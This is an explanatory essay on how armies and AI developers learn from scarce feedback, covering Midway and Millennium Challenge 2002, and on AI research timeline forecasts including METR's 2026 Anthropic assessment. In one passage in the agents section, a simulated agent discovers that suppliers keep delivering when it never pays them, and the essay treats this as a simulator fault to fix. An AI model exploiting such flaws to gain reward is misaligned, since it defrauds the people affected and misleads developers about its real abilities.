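A force can also learn from other countries' wars. When Russia and Japan fought in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905, European armies sent observers, who saw trenches, barbed wire and machine guns ten years before the First World War. They also saw Japanese infantry attack such defences and win. Japan suffered nearly 60,000 casualties in the siege of Port Arthur alone, but it captured the port.

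Many European officers concluded that attacks could still succeed if soldiers had enough courage and their commanders accepted heavy losses. This fairly described the attacks they had seen, but none of those had been against an enemy with far more artillery, railways to bring up reserves and a front too long to go round. In August 1914 France attacked in the open, and about 27,000 of its soldiers died on the 22nd alone.

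The armies did respond to Manchuria. Several bought more machine guns, and Germany in particular invested in heavy howitzers. But they mostly accepted lessons that improved their existing plans and resisted those that threatened the plans. Governments expected that a long war would ruin their economies, so generals needed a way to win quickly, and the Japanese victories seemed to provide one. Cavalry had achieved little in Manchuria, but many cavalry officers blamed Russian timidity, poor training and lack of effort, as Levitt and March would have predicted.

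Better observation wouldn't have settled the argument. Every observer could count the dead at Port Arthur, but judging whether the attacks were a mistake also required knowing what would have happened if the Japanese had waited, which nobody could observe.

### Rulings that protected the plan

Players in a war game can at least try the alternative, provided the people in charge accept the result. In May 1942, Japanese officers gamed their planned attack on Midway. An umpire rolled dice and ruled that American bombers from the island had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the number of hits so that only one sank, and that one later returned to play. A month later, American aircraft sank all four Japanese carriers in the real attack.

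The umpire's ruling concerned land-based bombers, but at Midway those hit none of the carriers. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki may have been right that the dice had given the bombers too many hits, but by correcting the ruling, the staff lost a chance to ask what they would do if they suddenly had no carriers.

Sixty years later, the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that tested new ideas for fighting a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, and he attacked first, with missiles and small boats. In the computer simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They also told the enemy side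 to switch on radars where American forces could find them, and Van Riper gave up command in protest.

The organisers replied that thousands of troops were waiting to train and that stopping after the first days would have wasted the rest of the exercise. They also argued that the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to shore. Restarting was reasonable, but the restrictions on what the enemy could do afterwards are harder to defend, because they made the later American success poor evidence that the new ideas worked. The organisers could have restarted the battle, left Van Riper free to try something else, and reported both results.

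### From armies to AI agents

None of these military studies covers AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference. The most obvious difference is how lessons spread. Topgun took about three years to train 200 aviators, who then had to teach everyone else. A developer can deploy an improvement to every copy of a model the same day, and the copies aren't reassigned just after learning something. But models become obsolete, and when a developer trains a new one from scratch, the lessons stored in the old one's weights are lost unless the developer kept records of the attempts or wrote the lessons down.

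Agents should also get more from reviews than soldiers do. Soldiers spend much of a review establishing what happened, while an agent's log contains every command it gave and every reply. In a simulator, a developer can also restart from just before a bad decision and run a thousand copies, each with a different choice. An army can't refight a battle with the same rested troops. GEPA, which rewrites an agent's instructions based on records of its attempts, already resembles an after-action review. But a log of real work covers only the agent's side. If a customer leaves without explanation, the log won't show why, so somebody has to ask the customer, as an army asks its opposing force.

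An agent that practises negotiation against copies of itself may meet little variety, however many copies there are. It is closer to an Air Force pilot of the 1960s, who knew only how to fight another American jet, than to a Topgun student, who flew against aircraft that behaved differently from his own. Self-play worked for OpenAI Five because its human opponents played the same game by the same rules, whereas a supplier may use a tactic that no copy would think of. Opponents also adapt. North Vietnamese pilots switched from dogfights to ambushes when they were losing, and companies will change how they deal with agents once they learn the agents' habits.

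Developers will meet Van Riper's problem far more often than generals do, because an agent can make millions of attempts and Van Riper had only a few days. Suppose an agent running a simulated company discovers that suppliers keep delivering even if it never pays them. That is a fault in the simulator, and the developer should fix it before training rewards the agent for fraud. But if the agent finds that it earns more by dropping the company's best-known product, that could be another fault or a valuable discovery. The developer has to work out which, since removing every strange result will produce an agent that confirms existing beliefs about business, and removing none will produce one that is good at exploiting software.

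Comparison with real results can separate faults from discoveries, and most developers are better placed than armed forces to make it. Tests of the Sparrow missile had predicted about 35 hits from 50 shots, but at its success rate in combat, 50 shots produce about four kills. A developer with agents in a thousand real shops would notice an error of that size within days, if it had written down the simulator's predictions beforehand. If the work takes a year and few customers attempt it, the developer might take as long to notice as the US Navy took to find out that its torpedoes ran too deep.

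## How forecasters treat the feedback problem

Forecasters who predict when AI will take over whole jobs have to account for work that gives little feedback. Most include this problem in a growth rate instead of modeling it separately, so readers have to work out what the forecaster assumed. Many of these forecasts are about AI research, because agents that could do it might then remove other obstacles, including scarce feedback.

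### A gap after the benchmarks

*Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, meaning a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's trend. The other starts from the date when agents will have mastered RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, and adds time for each ability that the job requires but the benchmark doesn't test, such as working without externally provided feedback.

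Three sets of median estimates put the total time to close all the gaps at 30 to 75 months, if people did all the research and only software improved. Help from AI would shorten this. If it doubled the pace of research, a six-month gap would take three months to close. In a typical run of the model, scarce feedback therefore delays the superhuman coder by a few months, or a few years at most. The median dates from this method ranged from 2027 to 2032, but two of the three 80% ranges ran past 2050, which leaves some chance that a gap hardly closes.

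Forecasters who add up gaps assume that researchers can close each one with enough work. Under the ceiling version of the bottleneck argument, that assumption is false. Critics also object that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear after agents close the listed ones.

The forecasters' next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), relied on time horizons to predict when AI would become an automated coder, meaning that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. Scarce feedback should make later doublings harder, so it would affect this parameter, and changing the parameter alone can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050. But the parameter also covers everything else that might make doublings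 harder or easier, and nobody has results from long enough tasks to estimate it well.

The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one forecaster's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtracted one from it first, so going from 1.5 times to 2 times normal speed counts as one doubling. If AI doesn't help with the parts of an engineer's job that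 give poor feedback, uplift stays low, so this measure implicitly captures some of the problem.

### A one-time rise in reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, makes the clearest case for a slowdown. It attributes the fast trend since 2024, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before, to laboratories moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which had been a tiny part of training.

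Suppose a laboratory uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning, then raises that share tenfold each year while its total computation grows 3.6-fold. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 36-fold a year. After two years the share reaches 100%, and reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the total. Ord estimated in October 2025 that laboratories had already increased computation for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million.

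This argument is about money and chips, and it would hold even if every result arrived instantly. It matters for feedback because long attempts are expensive, so once the budget grows more slowly, longer tasks will mean fewer attempts.

The post predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. It also suggested that a six-month time horizon, or about 1,000 working hours, would let companies roughly double the pace of their research. That horizon is 4.6 doublings from the working week reported in November 2026. Agents would reach it around April 2028 at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 16 months later, around August 2029, at one every seven months.

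The predicted slowdown hasn't shown up yet in METR's 50% horizons. Commenters under the post thought they saw it in the 80% horizons, where growth seemed to return to its old rate after o3, and Naam's critique makes a similar point about real work. The post also gives a reason to doubt its prediction. If laboratories found one way to speed up progress without using computing power any faster than before, they may find another.

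Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was a milder version of the same bet, since the long-run trend already implied a little under 20 hours. In March, she called the forecast much too conservative. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

The horizon reported in November, a working week, is well below that guess. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would be just over 50 hours at the end of the year. METR's newer tasks include more open-ended work, so the comparison isn't exact, but Cotra may have overcorrected.

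Forecasters in general have underestimated AI progress, as she did in January. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to be wary of predicting a bottleneck just because one seems due. However, a forecast can only be scored within 18 months if its result can be measured by then, so the results are better evidence about checkable work than about work that requires judgment.

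### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence against a bottleneck in AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews.

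METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

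METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. So the public can read METR's conclusion that no bottleneck is in sight, but not the reasons for it. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

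The index also provides little evidence about tasks where nobody agrees on the right answer. METR's finding could hold even if agents were improving twice as fast as before at checkable tasks and hardly at all at judgment. But people probably didn't produce this progress through checkable tasks alone. Someone also had to choose which ideas to pursue, and that evidently didn't stop the pace from doubling.

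Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour $L$ and computation for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally,

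$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{1/2}\, C^{1/2}$$

With $C$ unchanged, doubling or tripling the rate requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve.

Researchers get feedback from experiments, so a large exponent on $C$ could be a sign that feedback is scarce. If that exponent were 3/4 and the exponent on labour were 1/4, the same speed-up would need 16 to 81 times as much labour, which is more than the staff report. Taken at face value, the figures therefore suggest that researchers can learn much more from each experiment by thinking harder about it. However, they are informal reports from people who may not know how much faster they have become.

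### Moving the date to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about what 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would give. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

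All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. The date depends on what they extrapolate:

| What the method extrapolates | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
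| Growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods has a separate term for scarce feedback, but it can affect their forecasts through research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running. The full model gives a date five to seven months earlier than the simple extrapolation of taste. Its assumption about taste could explain some of that gap, since in its median run AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The date is also earlier because the model allows for further automation.

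That assumption looks generous given METR's finding, later the same month, that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but the speed-up at Anthropic could also have come from a lot of fast, competent work directed by people with good taste. If so, replacing those people may take longer than the full model implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

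Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Such acceleration requires better models to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research, and that research to produce still better models.

Davidson's view changed most on the first of these links, because a moderate rise in scores on the capabilities index brought a large increase in research labour. It changed only slightly on the second. Some economists hold that when one input to research speeds up and another doesn't, the slower input limits overall progress. At Anthropic, labour sped up and computing power didn't, yet progress roughly doubled, so Davidson considers the strong version of this view refuted. A shortage of computing power for experiments could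 still arise later. Some algorithms may also prove useful only at a larger scale than anyone has trained before, and extra labour can't test those without enough computing power.

### Papers that reviewers rejected

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the AI Futures update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that forecasts of this kind measure the wrong thing. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

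This evidence is relevant because a paper has to contain a question worth asking. It comes from one round of tests, so it can show that a gap exists but not that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Redwood Research had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was only two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly. OpenAI's November data imply a much larger difference, but OpenAI counts any human intervention as a failure. So the gap between easily checked work and other work may have opened mainly because agents became extremely good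 at the former, while their performance on the latter kept improving at an ordinary pace.

Kapoor and colleagues don't give a date for any of this. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect society to transform only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might design drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat such delays as a problem to work on, and ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

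### What the dates depend on

Much of the disagreement is about how checkable AI research is. A researcher with an idea for a better training method can often try it on a small model overnight and measure how well the model predicts text. It is much harder to check a decision about which line of research to follow for a year. If AI made the checkable part of the job instant and gave no help with the rest, a tenfold uplift would require the checkable part to be 90% of researchers' time. Cotra's estimate therefore implies that judgment takes up very little of a researcher's day, that AI already helps with it, or that trying a hundred mediocre ideas can replace choosing one good one. The AI Futures forecast depends on something like this being true and remaining true. Kapoor and colleagues expect that it won't be enough to get agents all the way through open-ended research.

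Automated researchers might also find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples. People already learn this way, so it is possible. Progress would be fairly easy to check, because a laboratory can hold back an unfamiliar skill and count how many attempts a model needs to learn it. This research, which has plentiful feedback, could therefore solve the problem for work that has little. *METR Time Horizons* lists progress on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, among the things that could prove its predicted slowdown wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecast for other professions depends more on this possibility than its forecast for AI research does. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which leaves very little time to collect feedback from each profession in the ordinary way.

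Even Patel, who made the argument about slow feedback in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. The two views are compatible if AI researchers find a better way for AI to learn before the shortage of feedback stops their progress. But in the formula from Cotra's 2020 report, a better learner only needs fewer stretches of experience, and the effective horizon length of each one stays the same. An agent that learned as efficiently as the best human founder would still have to wait for customers to respond to its product.

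Forecasters also differ on whether skill at checkable work carries over to judgment, and some of their forecasts require much more carryover than others. Davidson's argument requires agents to become good only at AI research. The forecast for all white-collar work requires them to become good with patients, pupils and customers too, unless automated researchers find another way to teach them. *METR Time Horizons* allows that agents may reach the top of METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without becoming generally capable. Someone who expects that can accept that Anthropic's progress has doubled without changing their forecast date for other professions.
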